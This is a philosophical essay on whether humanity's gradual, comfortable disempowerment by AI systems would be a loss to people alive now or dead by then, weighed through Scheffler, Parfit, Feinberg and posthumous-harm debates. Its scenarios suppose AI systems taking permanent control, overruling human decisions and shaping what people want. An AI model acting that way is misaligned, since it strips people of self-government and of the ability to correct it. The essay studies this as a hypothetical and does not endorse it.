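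Scheffler understands traditions as practices that people organise to preserve what they value beyond any one lifetime. *The Significance of Future Generations* (Altshuler, 2020) gives the examples of rabbinical study, stamp collecting and Cajun cooking, all of which people could keep up without any influence over the course of civilisation. But Scheffler also says that people who take part in a tradition can see themselves as custodians of its values, and some traditions give their custodians real decisions to make. If AI systems decided what the law would be, judges who went on hearing cases and writing opinions would be doing something closer to historical re-enactment than to law.

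Scheffler observes that some people care about the survival of their nation or people almost as much as the survival of their loved ones. A comfortable disempowerment would not threaten someone's wish for there to be Basque speakers in two hundred years, but it would completely frustrate a wish for the Basques to govern themselves. The second kind of wish is common enough outside philosophy, since many people have fought for national independence when foreign rule threatened neither their lives nor their incomes.

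Children could still go to Maria's school after 2080 to learn to read and play the violin. But suppose her grandparents founded it so that the children of ordinary families would grow up to have a say in how the country was run. Then part of Maria's work all these years has been to prepare pupils, and through them their children, for a role that will no longer exist. She has lost something, though much less than she would lose to the asteroid.

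### Contented descendants

Someone who thinks comfort is enough can reply that hardly anyone has ever had control over humanity's future. A medieval peasant who planted an orchard for her great-grandchildren had no say in how the kingdom was run, and no reason to think they would either. Nobody thinks this made the orchard less worth planting. Even now, a single voter in a country of fifty million people has almost no influence on its course, and humanity as a whole has never chosen its course, which has been driven by wars, markets and inventions. If people could live well and pass things on in these conditions, it seems that future generations can give us what we depend on them for without controlling humanity's future.

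Some explanations of why posterity matters support this reply. In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler argues that we care about later generations largely because they let us partly survive through the works, memories and other traces we leave behind. Hans Morgenthau, a political thinker Altshuler discusses in the 2020 chapter, wrote in 1961 that nuclear war would destroy this kind of immortality by destroying both our works and the civilisation they belong to. A comfortable disempowerment needn't destroy either, and contented people can still remember us.

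On the alternative outlook that Cholbi describes, a person can want humanity to continue without wanting to feel at home in its future or wanting it to preserve her values. She may not see her life as a story that later generations have to complete. She may think only that the world is better with more good lives in it, and then a comfortable disempowerment gives her everything she hoped for. But she would struggle to make a posterity complaint even about extinction, because her reason for regretting it has nothing to do with her own life.

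Cholbi also points out that we can value something without wanting to keep it forever. Childhood is valuable, but it would be a mistake to want to remain a child. A defender of comfort might say that human self-government was also good for us once and that we have now outgrown it. The comparison doesn't fit very well, because children who grow up take over decisions from their guardians, while disempowered people would be handing them back.

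The argument about the peasant is harder to answer. Her descendants did eventually get a say, and until then the decisions she had no part in were at least made by humans, so other people could resist or reverse them. Permanent disempowerment ends any possibility of self-government. But if most of what posterity adds to our lives comes from the next few generations, a change that came twenty generations after the peasant can't have added much to her life. The prospect of self-government matters more to people who are themselves struggling for it. A suffragist who expected to die before women won the vote would have had good reason to mind if nobody was ever going to vote again.

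A comfortable future is therefore enough for much of what people do, and for some people it may be enough for everything they do. A man who has devoted himself to his family, his orchard and the village choir might have a strong complaint about universal infertility but none about comfortable disempowerment.

Simone de Beauvoir, the French existentialist, offers an argument that would give him one. As Altshuler explains it, she was troubled by the thought that every project ends and then seems to have been pointless. She answered that whatever we make can be a starting point for other people. Engineers build bridges hoping that others will use them, and Altshuler adds that he writes articles hoping that others will develop his ideas. But people can take up our projects only if their basic needs are met and they are free, which means they may also refuse. Anyone who acts at all is therefore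 committed to the freedom of those who come later.

If Beauvoir is right, even the man with the orchard needs his successors to be free, but he may not need them to control the course of civilisation. People in a comfortable but disempowered world could still prune his trees, neglect them or cut them down, though they couldn't take up projects that require self-government, such as writing a new constitution. Beauvoir's argument gives a deeper reason to care about successors' freedom, but the people who lose most are still those whose projects only a self-governing society can continue.

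### AI systems as heirs

So far the AI systems in Maria's story have only kept people comfortable. Suppose instead that they care about what she cares about. They do physics, write novels, argue about justice, and honour the people who did these things before them.

Danaher thinks we have reason to create beings of roughly this kind. He argues that we have reason to pursue whatever is most likely to secure the collective afterlife, because it helps to make our lives meaningful. Artificial offspring who perceived the world much as we do and shared many of our values, but were less prone to disease and infirmity, might be more likely to last than our biological descendants. He doesn't claim that this reason outweighs our other obligations. He stresses that his concern, as in the posterity complaint, is the effect on people living now.

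Crocker tells a similar story about aliens. As the last people in an infertile world grow old, aliens crash-land on earth, eagerly learn our culture, and are soon arguing with these people about whether Hamlet was really mad. Crocker thinks the last people would still regret the end of humanity, but much less than if human culture were ending too. If AI systems took the aliens' place, he thinks almost everything would depend on whether they could be conscious. Maria might be glad that a machine had kept every recording of Mozart, but if it got nothing out of listening to them, it would be storing the music more than inheriting it.

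Conscious heirs who shared our values would make up for some of the losses from disempowerment. The political philosopher would have readers who could act on her arguments, and judges would again decide cases. Someone who cared only that these traditions continued, not who continued them, might have no complaint left.

Danaher and Crocker, however, offer these heirs as an alternative to human descendants or as a consolation for having none. Maria has human descendants, so her position is more like that of a woman who leaves the family firm to her two children, one of whom takes complete control and pays the other a generous allowance for life. The woman has nothing to regret if she cared only about the firm, but if she hoped her children would run it together, its success under one of them doesn't give her what she wanted. Similarly, human beings, persons and our values could all survive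 in Maria's future, so that it contained everything on the list in Scheffler's footnote, but it would still lack human beings who carried those values forward by their own decisions.

Better heirs wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Meijers and Wolters explain that Scheffler's reasons depend on our attachments to things that already exist, and that we aren't attached in the same way to things that could exist, however valuable they might be. Maria is attached to human beings, and in 2026 she can't be attached in the same way to AI systems that nobody has built. But by 2045 she may have taught alongside AI systems for years and come to think of some as colleagues. If she then saw them as part of the "we" whose future mattered to her, she would lose less from the transfer of power.

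### Changed futures and stolen ones

Maria can't expect later generations to keep everything she valued. Suppose her great-grandchildren close the school because they think that shutting children up in classrooms is cruel. She would be sorry if she knew. But if they reached this view by themselves, nobody has taken their future away from them or from her, whether or not the dead may bind the living. Scheffler expects later people to change in ways we wouldn't welcome, and Beauvoir thinks the risk that they will reject our projects comes with their freedom.

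For Altshuler, whether change is harmless or disastrous depends on how continuous it is. He thinks that replacing our culture with an entirely different one would be very like the doomsday scenario. If a nuclear war destroyed the United States, Americans would find little comfort in other people eventually resettling the land. He contrasts this with immigration, where cultures merge gradually and we can contribute to the lives of the people who join us.

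This works well for cultural change but gives the wrong answer about gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process with no sudden break, in which each year's institutions and customs could grow out of the previous year's. People could lose all influence without anyone noticing a moment when they were replaced.

A better question is whether later people could have chosen differently and can still change their minds. Imagine two versions of the year 2150 in which hardly anyone reads novels. In one, people came to prefer other things, but libraries kept the books and a few enthusiasts have started reading them again. In the other, AI systems that nobody can overrule decided that novels were bad for people and have steered everyone away from them since childhood. Even if both populations are equally content, their contentment counts for less in the second case because the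 AI systems shaped what people want. Parents also shape what their children want, but children can grow up, disagree and do things differently.

The distinction is hardest to apply when people give up control voluntarily. Suppose that in 2080, after years of honest debate, humanity votes to let AI systems make all the important decisions permanently. Maria has less to object to than she would if a company had done the same thing in secret, because the people she was relying on made the choice themselves. But she was also relying on them to leave later generations a choice, and those generations won't be able to reverse the decision.

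## Deciding whether a loss to posterity can be a loss to you

People care about many things that make no difference to how well their own lives go. Someone can follow a murder trial in another country for months, hoping for an acquittal, and weep when the defendant is convicted, but the conviction ruins the defendant's life, not theirs. Maria wanted later generations to run their own affairs, and in versions A and C they lose the power to do so in 2045, but that alone doesn't show that her own life goes worse.

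Whether a loss to posterity can be a loss to you depends on what well-being is, or what makes a life go well for the person living it. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted the answers into three kinds, and most philosophers still use his classification. According to hedonism, the best life for you is the happiest one. According to desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils your desires. According to objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for you whether or not you want them.

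### What Maria loses on each theory

If hedonism is true, Maria's loss in version A is exactly as large as her unhappiness over the sixteen years in which she knows. She loses only her peace of mind, which a sedative might restore. In version C she dies content, so nothing bad has happened to her. O'Neill (2008), in *Happiness and the Good Life*, points out that hedonists can have only an impartial moral concern for what happens after their deaths, because it can't affect how well their own lives go.

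*Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood 2025) discusses two famous counterexamples to the natural view that an event can't be bad for you if it never affects your experience. Thomas Nagel imagined a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but are polite to his face. On a hedonist view, this is no misfortune for him as long as he never suffers from it. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. Many people think they would be better off really doing these things, even if they couldn't tell the difference.

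If they are right, Maria's ignorance in version C doesn't prove that she has lost nothing. But the fate of humanity is much less clearly part of Maria's life than a man's friendships are part of his.

Fred Feldman has described a less strict hedonism, on which only pleasures are good for us but a pleasure's value depends partly on whether the thing we are pleased about is true. If Maria often enjoyed the thought that her pupils' grandchildren would help to run the country, then in version C her enjoyment was worth less than she supposed, and she suffers a loss. Oddly, though, a colleague who worked just as hard for the same end but was too busy to enjoy the thought of it would lose nothing.

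According to the simplest desire theory, Maria loses as much in A as in C, apart from any distress. She wanted people to stay in charge and they didn't, and it doesn't matter whether she heard about it. But the theory also implies that anyone who wanted this as strongly loses just as much, including people who never worked for it, which weakens her case.

On objective list theories, the answer depends on the list. Parfit's examples of things that might be bad for us include being deceived, so Maria has a loss in version C because people lie to her. But she would have the same sort of loss if they lied to her about her pension. We can isolate the loss of humanity's future by supposing that nobody lies and the news never reaches her. She still has a false belief, and Heathwood notes that some objective list theorists might count false beliefs as bad for us. By that standard, an actor who dies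 wrongly expecting a certain director to win an Oscar has one more bad thing in his life. Maria's mistake is about something more important, but she wasn't complaining about having a false belief.

Achievement, which often appears on such lists, fits her case better. If part of her life's work was to prepare children to govern themselves, she achieves less if they never do.

A theorist could also put humanity's self-government on the list directly. Disempowerment would then be bad for everyone alive, even those who don't care about it. But this view confuses what is good with what is good for someone. Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest*, explains the difference with the example of a contented scoundrel. It would be good if he became honest and kind, but if he has no wish to be good and benefits from being bad, the change may not be in his interest. Likewise, humanity's self-government may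 be good without benefiting someone who has never thought about it.

Parfit ends by suggesting, as a possible compromise, that what is good for people is doing worthwhile things that they strongly want to be doing. On this view, Maria suffers a loss only if preparing children for self-government was worth doing and she cared about doing it.

### Desires about your own life

Parfit rejects the simplest desire theory because of a case in which he meets a stranger who apparently has a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger later does, but Parfit never hears of it. On the simplest theory, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. He therefore considers a narrower theory, the Success Theory, which counts only your desires about your own life.

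Parfit would deny that Maria can get around this restriction by saying that she wants to have belonged to a species that stayed free. He would reply that this isn't really a desire about her life. If Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius. Philosophers call this a mere Cambridge change. Maria's reworded desire is about the species, and it involves her only in the way that the shaving example involves Confucius.

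Some desires about other people do pass the test. Parfit imagines that he is an exile who will never hear from his children again. He says that if an avalanche kills one of them, this isn't bad for Parfit himself. But suppose he had tried hard to give them a good start, and their lives go wrong partly because of his mistakes. One can't find work because of the education he chose, another has a breakdown and a third becomes a petty thief. He strongly wanted to be a successful parent and he has failed, so his life has gone worse even though he doesn't know it.

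Maria's case falls between the two. She taught well, and her pupils lost their say in the world through no mistake of hers, so she seems like the parent whose child dies in the avalanche. But wanting to do something well is different from wanting it to succeed. If a man spends ten years building a boat and lightning burns it the night before the launch, he is no worse a boatbuilder, but ten years of his life have come to nothing. His desire to see the boat sail was about his own life, because he had spent so much of it building the boat. If Maria spent thirty years preparing children to be citizens, her desire that they become citizens is about her own life in the same way.

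Most hopes for humanity can fail without any loss to the people who hold them. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease, and strongly wanting the stranger to be cured. If the cure comes long after he has forgotten the meeting, it doesn't make his own life go better. A person who hopes that people will always govern themselves, but has done nothing towards it, is in the same position.

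Heathwood considers the related proposal that we are harmed when our aims, rather than our desires, are frustrated. You have an aim, in this sense, only if you do something to bring it about, and Parfit did nothing to cure the stranger. But very little action may be needed. In Heathwood's example, Zed has the aim that people cremate his remains simply because he has told them he wants it. If that is enough, anyone who has signed a petition about AI has an aim that disempowerment would frustrate. It seems better to say that frustrating a person's aim harms her more when the aim takes up more of her life.

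Mark Overvold proposed a stricter test, which counts only desires for events that can't happen at a time unless you exist at that time. Humanity could lose control in 2045 with or without Maria, so by this test the event isn't bad for her even in version A. But the test excludes too much. Parfit's children could go wrong whether or not he was still alive, so it also implies that his failure as a parent was no loss to him. The test rules out harm by events after death too, an idea Overvold found hard to make sense of, but that is a separate problem.

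The strength of a desire may also be a poor guide to how much its frustration matters. Parfit imagines someone injecting you with an addictive drug. You then wake every morning with an overwhelming desire for another dose, which you can always get but which gives you no pleasure. You would fulfill thousands of strong desires and be no better off. He therefore prefers theories that count only what you want for your life as a whole, or a large part of it. On such a view, what Maria wanted her life to be about matters more than how upset she would be on the day she heard the news.

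### Having a stake

Feinberg reaches a similar conclusion from the law. He defines harm as the invasion of an interest, and says that you have an interest in something when you stand to gain or lose depending on what happens to it. Some interests, such as health and enough money to live on, are means to almost anything else you might want. The others, which he calls ulterior interests, rest on long-term goals that people value at least partly for their own sake, such as raising a family, writing a book or advancing a cause.

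Wanting something badly isn't enough to give you a stake in it. Feinberg says that most football fans have no stake in their team's victory unless they have bet on it. An ulterior interest requires a deep-rooted, stable desire for something you can reasonably hope for and can influence by your own efforts. Maria's desires for her school and her daughter meet these conditions, but her desires for the course of civilisation as a whole hardly do, since she is one of eight billion people.

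Feinberg and Parfit disagree about the avalanche. Feinberg thinks that if someone has a lasting desire for another person's well-being, whatever harms the second person also harms the first. He thinks it beyond doubt that maiming a child harms a loving parent. He distinguishes this from our sympathy for a stranger knocked down by a hit-and-run driver, which may make us unhappy but leaves our own interests largely as they were. Feinberg's verdict seems more natural, since few parents would agree that a child's death was bad for them only if they had caused it or heard about it.

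The political philosopher Brian Barry held instead that a person who makes sacrifices for others lets her principles override her interests. If so, Maria's hopes for her pupils are not part of her own good, because they are unselfish. Feinberg replied with the example of a father who wrongly favours his own children over his neighbours'. We call him selfish, but Barry's account would make it hard to say why, since neither family's welfare would be one of his interests.

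The economist Amartya Sen similarly separated what someone achieves for a cause from her personal well-being. O'Neill answers that we do many of the things that make our lives go well without aiming at our own good. A person who helps a friend purely for the friend's sake isn't pursuing her own well-being, but the friendship is still a large part of it.

Feinberg also distinguishes the fulfilment of a want, which happens when what you wanted comes about, from the satisfaction you feel when you believe it has. In one of his examples, a man spends thirty years building up an institution. A month before he dies, it collapses and he is disgraced, but his friends hide this from him and he dies contented. Feinberg thinks it fairly uncontroversial that the man was grievously harmed. The man's situation is close to Maria's in version C, except that her school is still standing and only one of its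 purposes has failed.

### Whether everyone has a stake in posterity

On Feinberg's account, only people who have invested something in the future have a stake in it. In *Why Care About the Future?*, Partridge (1981) argued that all of us need to make such investments. He claimed that a healthy person identifies with communities, places, causes and ideals outside herself and hopes they will flourish after her death. He called this self-transcendence. Three decades before Scheffler's asteroid thought experiment, he asked readers to imagine that the sun would destroy the earth in two hundred years. He expected most of them to find the thought dreadful, even though nobody they loved would be alive then.

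He had several explanations. Following the philosophers George Herbert Mead and John Dewey, he held that a self develops only through dealings with other people, so concern for things beyond oneself is part of being a person. He also thought that we come to see the things that matter to us as important in themselves, and so care what happens to them after we die. And he argued that lacking such concerns harms people by making them narcissistic or alienated from the world around them.

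Partridge described all this as speculation in moral psychology. The hardest case for him is someone rich, healthy and charming who cares only about his own satisfaction and usually gets it. Partridge only suspected that such a life would come to feel confined. In reply, Trisel (2004) called the claim that our lives would be empty without future generations greatly exaggerated.

Maria's case raises a further problem for Partridge's argument, which concerns the benefits of caring about the future, however the future turns out. Partridge compared self-transcendence to exercise, and in version C Maria has practiced it all her life by caring about her school and her country. This has kept her from being alienated or self-absorbed, and she would have had the same benefits if humanity had kept its future. So Partridge may explain why nearly everyone has reason to care about posterity, but he doesn't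 show that anyone is worse off when posterity fails. He may not have meant to, since Heathwood counts him among the philosophers who deny that events after a person's death can harm her.

### Whether later people can make our lives succeed

In *Future Generations*, O'Neill (1993) thinks posterity can do something for us, because later people help to determine whether our work succeeds. Philosophers had generally assumed that it can't.

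O'Neill's main example is the nineteenth-century mathematician William Rowan Hamilton, who spent his later years on quaternions, a kind of number he believed would be as important to his century as calculus had been to the seventeenth. They weren't, and a biographer called his belief in them a tragedy. O'Neill then invents a Chinese physicist, Li He, who shows long afterwards that quaternions solve deep problems in quantum theory. If this had happened, O'Neill says, it would have made Hamilton's life better, because Hamilton cared about achieving something, not just feeling that he had.

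The argument applies to anyone whose work depends on later work. O'Neill chose science as his example because success there clearly passes between generations. He also applies the argument to relationships, since a painful quarrel can turn out to have started a deeper friendship. In both cases, you can't tell what an episode was worth without knowing what came of it.

The example is weak. If quaternions really are the key to quantum theory, they already were when Hamilton was alive, and Li He only discovered this. Hamilton's theory would have been just as good if humanity had died out the next day and nobody had ever learned of it, because a theorem can be true without anyone using it. Later people make a difference only when the success of the work consists in something they do, as with a school for citizens, which needs citizens to succeed.

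We also risk judging lives as if they were stories. O'Neill discusses an experiment by Ed Diener and colleagues in which people rated fictional lives and judged a wonderful life that ended early to be better than the same life with extra years that were merely good. As O'Neill says, this may be how such a life looks to a spectator, but it doesn't follow that the extra years were bad for the person who lived them. Maria's biography would certainly have a sadder last chapter if humanity lost its future, but her claim has to rest on what she was trying to do.

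Contrary to O'Neill, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* holds that remote future people cannot affect how well present people's lives go, at least if well-being has a subjective component. That is correct if the component is a feeling. But if it is a desire, as on the Success Theory, it may be a desire for something that only later people can bring about.

### Members of a community and authors of a life

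A mathematician's successors can be anyone who understands mathematics, perhaps including AI systems. The Australian philosopher Janna Thompson starts from a closer relationship, between citizens of a political community that outlasts them. She uses the term "lifetime-transcending interests" for interests that reach beyond a person's own life, such as an interest in what becomes of her country after she dies. These interests are among the key ideas in the University of Notre Dame's *Janna Thompson's "Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity"*. Thompson thinks citizens have duties to other generations because people who expect their successors to respect their wills and maintain their institutions can't consistently ignore what their own predecessors expected of them.

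This suits a complaint about disempowerment better than O'Neill's example, because successors who decide nothing can't honour such expectations or deliberately set them aside. But it works only for people who see themselves as members of this kind of community, and many people think of their country mainly as the place where they live. Its weakest step is from having an expectation to being worse off if it isn't met. A man may reasonably expect his successors to count votes honestly in two hundred years, and they may wrong somebody if they don't, but his life isn't obviously worse for it.

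The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin offered a way to make that step. He used the term "critical interests" for interests that concern the point, shape or meaning of a person's whole life (The Spectator, 1993). If Maria sees preparing children for self-government as the point of her life, she has a critical interest in whether they can ever practise it. Another teacher who enjoys the same job but sees the point of her life in her marriage or her music has no such interest.

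Dworkin didn't use this idea to give everyone a stake in humanity. When he discusses the great importance we attach to the survival and prosperity of our species, in *Life's Dominion*, he is writing about intrinsic value, the kind that makes it a shame when a great painting burns, whoever owned it. In *The values of life*, den Hartogh (1997) raises another difficulty, objecting that Dworkin fails to distinguish things that have value to a person because she wants or enjoys them from things that have value to her because they objectively contribute to her well-being. If wanting is enough, a man acquires a critical interest in human freedom by sincerely announcing that it is the whole point of his life. If wanting isn't enough, Maria has to show that the school really did give her life its point.

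### A parent, a scientist, a villager and a well-wisher

The first case is a mother who loves her daughter but has no special interest in politics. The daughter is comfortable after 2045 but has lost her share in deciding where the world goes. On Feinberg's account, any harm to the daughter also harms her mother, whether or not the mother knows. On the Success Theory, the daughter's loss harms the mother only if she brought her daughter up to take part in public life. Any loss to the mother is probably small, because it can't be larger than the daughter's own, and a critic may say that including it counts the daughter's loss twice. If both are happy, hedonists will say that neither has lost anything.

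Whether a scientist loses anything depends on what her project was for. Suppose an ecologist has measured the fish in a lake for thirty years to begin a record that will take a century to complete. After 2045, AI systems continue the record and use it to look after the lake perfectly. If she wanted a healthy lake, she has everything she wanted, and none of these theories counts a loss to her unless the news makes her unhappy. If she wanted the people living around the lake to be able to manage it wisely themselves, the project has failed. That is a loss to her on the Success Theory, Feinberg's account and any objective list that includes achievement, even if she never hears of it.

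The loss can be harder to avoid for a member of a threatened tradition. A woman might, for example, have kept the minutes for thirty years in a village that has governed its shared pasture by open meeting for five hundred. The AI systems let the meetings continue but overrule their decisions at will. The pasture may be in better condition than ever, but she was handing on the villagers' power to decide, and they have lost it. She loses on the same theories as the ecologist, and her loss also fits what Thompson and Dworkin describe. An objective list theorist would add that the tradition must have been worth keeping. On that view, someone who had spent thirty years ensuring that only one family could speak at the meetings might have lost nothing of value.

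Maria resembles the villager in her work at the school and the parent in her love for her daughter. If she taught partly for the sake of self-government, she suffers a personal loss in both A and C on the Success Theory, on Feinberg's account and on any objective list that includes achievement. On ordinary hedonism, she suffers a loss only in A, and only if the news makes her unhappy. On Overvold's test or Barry's view, her hopes for later generations don't count towards her own good. If she taught only so that children could read and play the violin, she has only the parent's smaller loss.

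The well-wisher hopes that humanity will do well and would be sorry to learn that people had lost control of their future. That would be a loss to him only on the simplest desire theory, which Parfit's example of the stranger gives us good reason to reject, or on a hedonist view if the news made him unhappy. He may object to disempowerment as strongly as anyone, but he objects on other people's behalf. He could acquire a stake of his own by working for the cause, since Feinberg counts advancing a cause among ulterior interests. If he gave up his evenings for ten years to a campaign to keep people in charge of AI, the campaign's failure would be partly his, though writing one letter to his member of parliament would hardly be enough.

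## Handling losses that come after the complainant has died

In version B, Maria dies in 2061, correctly believing that people still run the world. Humanity loses control in 2080. If she taught partly so that self-government would continue, some of what she worked for then fails. It fails less badly than in the other versions, because a pupil who was ten in 2030 has had a say in public life until the age of sixty. But Maria is dead by 2080, and many people think it obvious that nothing can go wrong for someone who no longer exists.

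### The Epicurean challenge

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it has not come, and once it has come we don't exist. Luper (2007) points out in *Mortal Harm* that the same reasoning applies to everything that happens after we die. It raises two problems for Maria. One is who suffers the loss, since she no longer exists in 2080. The other is when she suffers it. If she suffers it after 2080, she doesn't exist at the time, and if she suffers it before 2061, the loss hasn't happened yet.

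Luper (2012), in *Retroactive Harms and Wrongs*, sets out the argument against posthumous harm. If an event harms us, we incur the harm at some time. If the event comes after our death, we incur the harm either while we are alive or when we don't exist. Nothing can incur harm while it doesn't exist. And we can't incur it while we are alive, because causes don't work backwards. So nothing that happens after we die can harm us.

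A delay between an act and its effect doesn't by itself prevent the act from harming someone. In Heathwood's example, a company dumps toxic waste near the house where a boy called Jules will be born two years later. The company can harm Jules even though he doesn't exist when it acts, because he will exist when he falls ill. Maria's case is different because she will already be dead when the loss comes.

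Someone can accept the argument about later events and still think that dying is bad for us. Maria's death in 2061 may deprive her of good years, whereas humanity's loss of control in 2080 doesn't shorten her life.

### Pitcher and Feinberg's answer

In 1984 the philosopher George Pitcher proposed that the victim of a harm that comes after death is the person who was once alive. He called this the "ante-mortem person", as distinct from the dead "post-mortem person", whom nobody can hurt (Hauskeller 2017). Joel Feinberg gave the same answer that year. He had earlier suggested that interests outlive their owners and are themselves harmed, but came to think this made each interest "a little person in its own right".

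What we are doing at one time often depends on what happens later. Scarre (2013), in *The Vulnerability of the Dead*, gives the example of Brown, who brings up his children to defend their religion. If they abandon it as soon as he is buried, he was raising backsliders all along, although nobody could have known it. Similarly, if humanity loses control in 2080, it was already true in 2030 that the self-government Maria was helping to hand on would last only fifty more years. According to Feinberg, the harm begins when a person acquires the interest that later events will defeat, which for Maria may be the year she started teaching.

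Critics call this backward causation. Heathwood replies with the example of Mia, who announces that she is smoking her last cigarette. Five years later she smokes another. That makes it true that the earlier cigarette wasn't her last, but it doesn't change the earlier cigarette. Her announcement was about the future, so its truth depended on the future. Maria's desire is also about the future, and the events of 2080 determine whether it was a desire that would fail. If having such a desire makes a person worse off while she has it, then Maria was worse off in 2030, without any backward causation.

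It also doesn't follow that the loss was inevitable. If people had prevented it in 2079, it would have been true all along that Maria's hope would be fulfilled. The account assumes, however, that statements about 2080 are already true or false in 2030. Someone who rejects this can say that Maria's desire becomes frustrated only in 2080. Heathwood thinks this view may have serious problems, but says backward causation isn't one of them.

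Joan Callahan raised a different objection. If the harm comes before the act, the culprits seem blameworthy before they have done anything, and in Maria's case perhaps before they were born. Raymond Belliotti answered that blame can begin with the act even if the harm began earlier. That seems right, since we blame people for what they do, and when the harm begins the culprits haven't yet acted.

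Our intuitions about particular cases give the account mixed support. Scarre imagines that King Priam dies contented just before the Greeks arrive, destroy Troy and kill his children. Few of us would say that everything had therefore gone well for him. But Scarre also imagines a painter, Vin Gough, who craves recognition, never gets it, and dies miserable. Critics later hail him as a genius, but it sounds strained to say that this made his wretched life better. Scarre explains this by saying that well-being has several parts, and that we think about whether Priam's achievements lasted but about how the painter's life felt. If the painter had been confident and had worked for posterity, its admiration might well have been good for him.

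Maria resembles Priam, though her loss is smaller and comes later. Scarre thinks the fall of Troy would probably have mattered less to Priam if it had come a hundred years after his death, because he is unlikely to have cared so much about such distant events. Nineteen years is well within the range Maria cared about, since her daughter is still alive.

### Other answers about timing

Luper agrees with Pitcher and Feinberg that we incur the harm before we die, a view called priorism. He argues for it partly by ruling out the alternatives. He says a creature can incur harm at a time only if it is "responsive" then, meaning that its well-being can rise or fall. A shoe isn't responsive, so having no friends isn't bad for it. A dead person isn't responsive either, whether well-being consists in pleasure, fulfilled desires or goods such as friendship and knowledge. So Maria could have been worse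 off in 2030, while she was alive, but not in 2080.

Luper's main example is close to hers. A man dies with a project almost finished. His daughter would have completed it, but his son destroys it just after the death. Luper thinks the son made his father's well-being lower than it would otherwise have been during the time the father cared about the project.

Harriet Baber thinks a person can be worse off at a time when she doesn't exist, which Luper finds impossible. Other philosophers look for something that still exists after death and can be harmed. Daniel Sperling posits a non-physical "Human Subject" that always exists. Christopher Frugé once proposed that we continue after death as abstract objects, although he now prefers Baber's view. Heathwood asks why harm to such a thing would be harm to me, and how anything could harm it when it isn't conscious.

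Dees (2019), in *Primum Non Nocere Mortuis*, offers a less mysterious candidate for what the loss damages, which is the person's life as a whole. He compares a life to Michelangelo's *Pietà*, which a man attacked with a hammer in 1972, more than four hundred years after the sculptor died. He argues that later events can damage what a life meant, even if they can't affect how it felt to live it. On this view, the damage to Maria's life happens in 2080, when the loss does, so it doesn't require backward causation. But a complaint has to be about what someone does to Maria, and damage to her life story may not count as something done to her. Belliotti also thinks that later events can lower the value of a life, but he concedes that this isn't the same as harming the person who lived it.

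One could also deny that the harm has a date. Heathwood objects that a headache is plainly bad for us while it hurts, and that making an exception only for harms after death looks arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002, revised July 2026) suggests a better version of the idea when discussing the harm of dying. To say that something was bad for a person overall is to compare her whole life with the life she would otherwise have had, and such a comparison is timelessly true, just as it is timelessly true that six is less than seven. If that works for Maria, she doesn't need a date for her loss, but she still needs to show that the life in which self-government ends in 2080 contains less that is good for her.

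Levenbook's *Welfare and Harm After Death* also leaves the timing open. According to Heathwood, she argues that sexually abusing a woman in a coma degrades the woman, whatever she experiences, and that abusing a corpse likewise degrades the person whose corpse it is. Levenbook claims only to have removed one obstacle to posthumous harm. Her argument does little to support Maria's complaint directly, because people can lose control of the future without anyone degrading a teacher who died nineteen years earlier. But if Levenbook is right about the corpse, events after a person's death can still be bad for her.

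Desires also change, which Heathwood considers a serious challenge for desire-based accounts. Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son wanted to ride a roller coaster when he turned fifty. If the son no longer wants to by then, staying at home seems to be no loss to him. A dead person no longer wants anything either, so by the same reasoning, leaving their past desires unfulfilled would seem to be no loss to them. Parfit replies that some desires are conditional on their own persistence and others aren't. I want to go for a walk this evening only if I still feel like it then, but Maria wants people to govern themselves even after she is no longer around to want it.

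Heathwood finds this reply incomplete. Suppose the boy had insisted that he wanted the ride even if he had changed his mind by then. We would still ignore him, perhaps rightly, but he has only made a wish. If he had spent forty years building the roller coaster and then lost all interest in it after a head injury, its demolition would look much more like a loss for him. Maria's case depends on the work she did, which her death doesn't undo.

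### The case against posthumous harm

Ernest Partridge thought that talk of harm to the dead was strictly senseless. *The interests of the dead* (2006) quotes him as saying that, after a death, phrases such as "harm to" and "interests of" are "prepositions with no objects". Callahan likewise held that an interest can't exist without someone who has it. This is a strong objection to Feinberg's early view, on which interests exist independently of their owners. It doesn't apply to his later view, because Maria's interest has an owner in 2030.

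Partridge had another argument that does. He said that an event can harm someone by thwarting a desire only if it happens while she still has the desire. Defenders of posthumous harm usually answer with Nagel's example of a man whose friends secretly despise him. If he is worse off, someone can be harmed without knowing it. Partridge agreed that the living man and the dead are comparable, but concluded that neither is harmed. That is consistent, but it commits him to saying that Maria loses nothing in version C either.

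Christopher Belshaw reaches a similar position from an account of what harm is. He holds that harm points "to some description of your internal condition", which has become worse than it was or than it would have been. Someone who breaks your leg or frightens you changes that condition, whereas strangers in another country who believe a lie about you change only your relation to them. On this account, death can harm us because it stops us from enjoying further good changes, but undetected slander and events after our death can't.

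Belshaw applies this to a writer whose book fails after her death. Her experience would have been the same if the book had done very well. Scarre replies that this assumes the point in dispute, since people who think achievement is part of well-being already deny that well-being depends only on experience. He seems right that the example doesn't resolve the dispute. But Belshaw's account explains why many people feel that the dead can't be harmed, and the rival account has to explain why they feel this if it is false.

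David Velleman makes a related point. He thinks we regard how well off someone is now as a fact about the present, not as a relation to her future. If we had met Maria in 2030 and found her healthy, busy and content, it would be strange to say we couldn't know how she was doing until 2080. A defender can answer that "how she is doing" normally means her health and mood, and that we do wait to see whether someone's work succeeds.

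James Stacey Taylor's *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* (2012) argues that we can neither harm nor wrong the dead. Taylor grants that later events can make earlier statements true, as in the case of Mia's cigarette. But a cigarette is no worse for turning out not to be the last, and he thinks Pitcher's followers still have to show that a person can become worse off in the same way. Heathwood thinks they can show this by appealing to the principle that frustrated desires are bad for us. Taylor can reject that principle, and according to Heathwood he does, since he defends hedonism.

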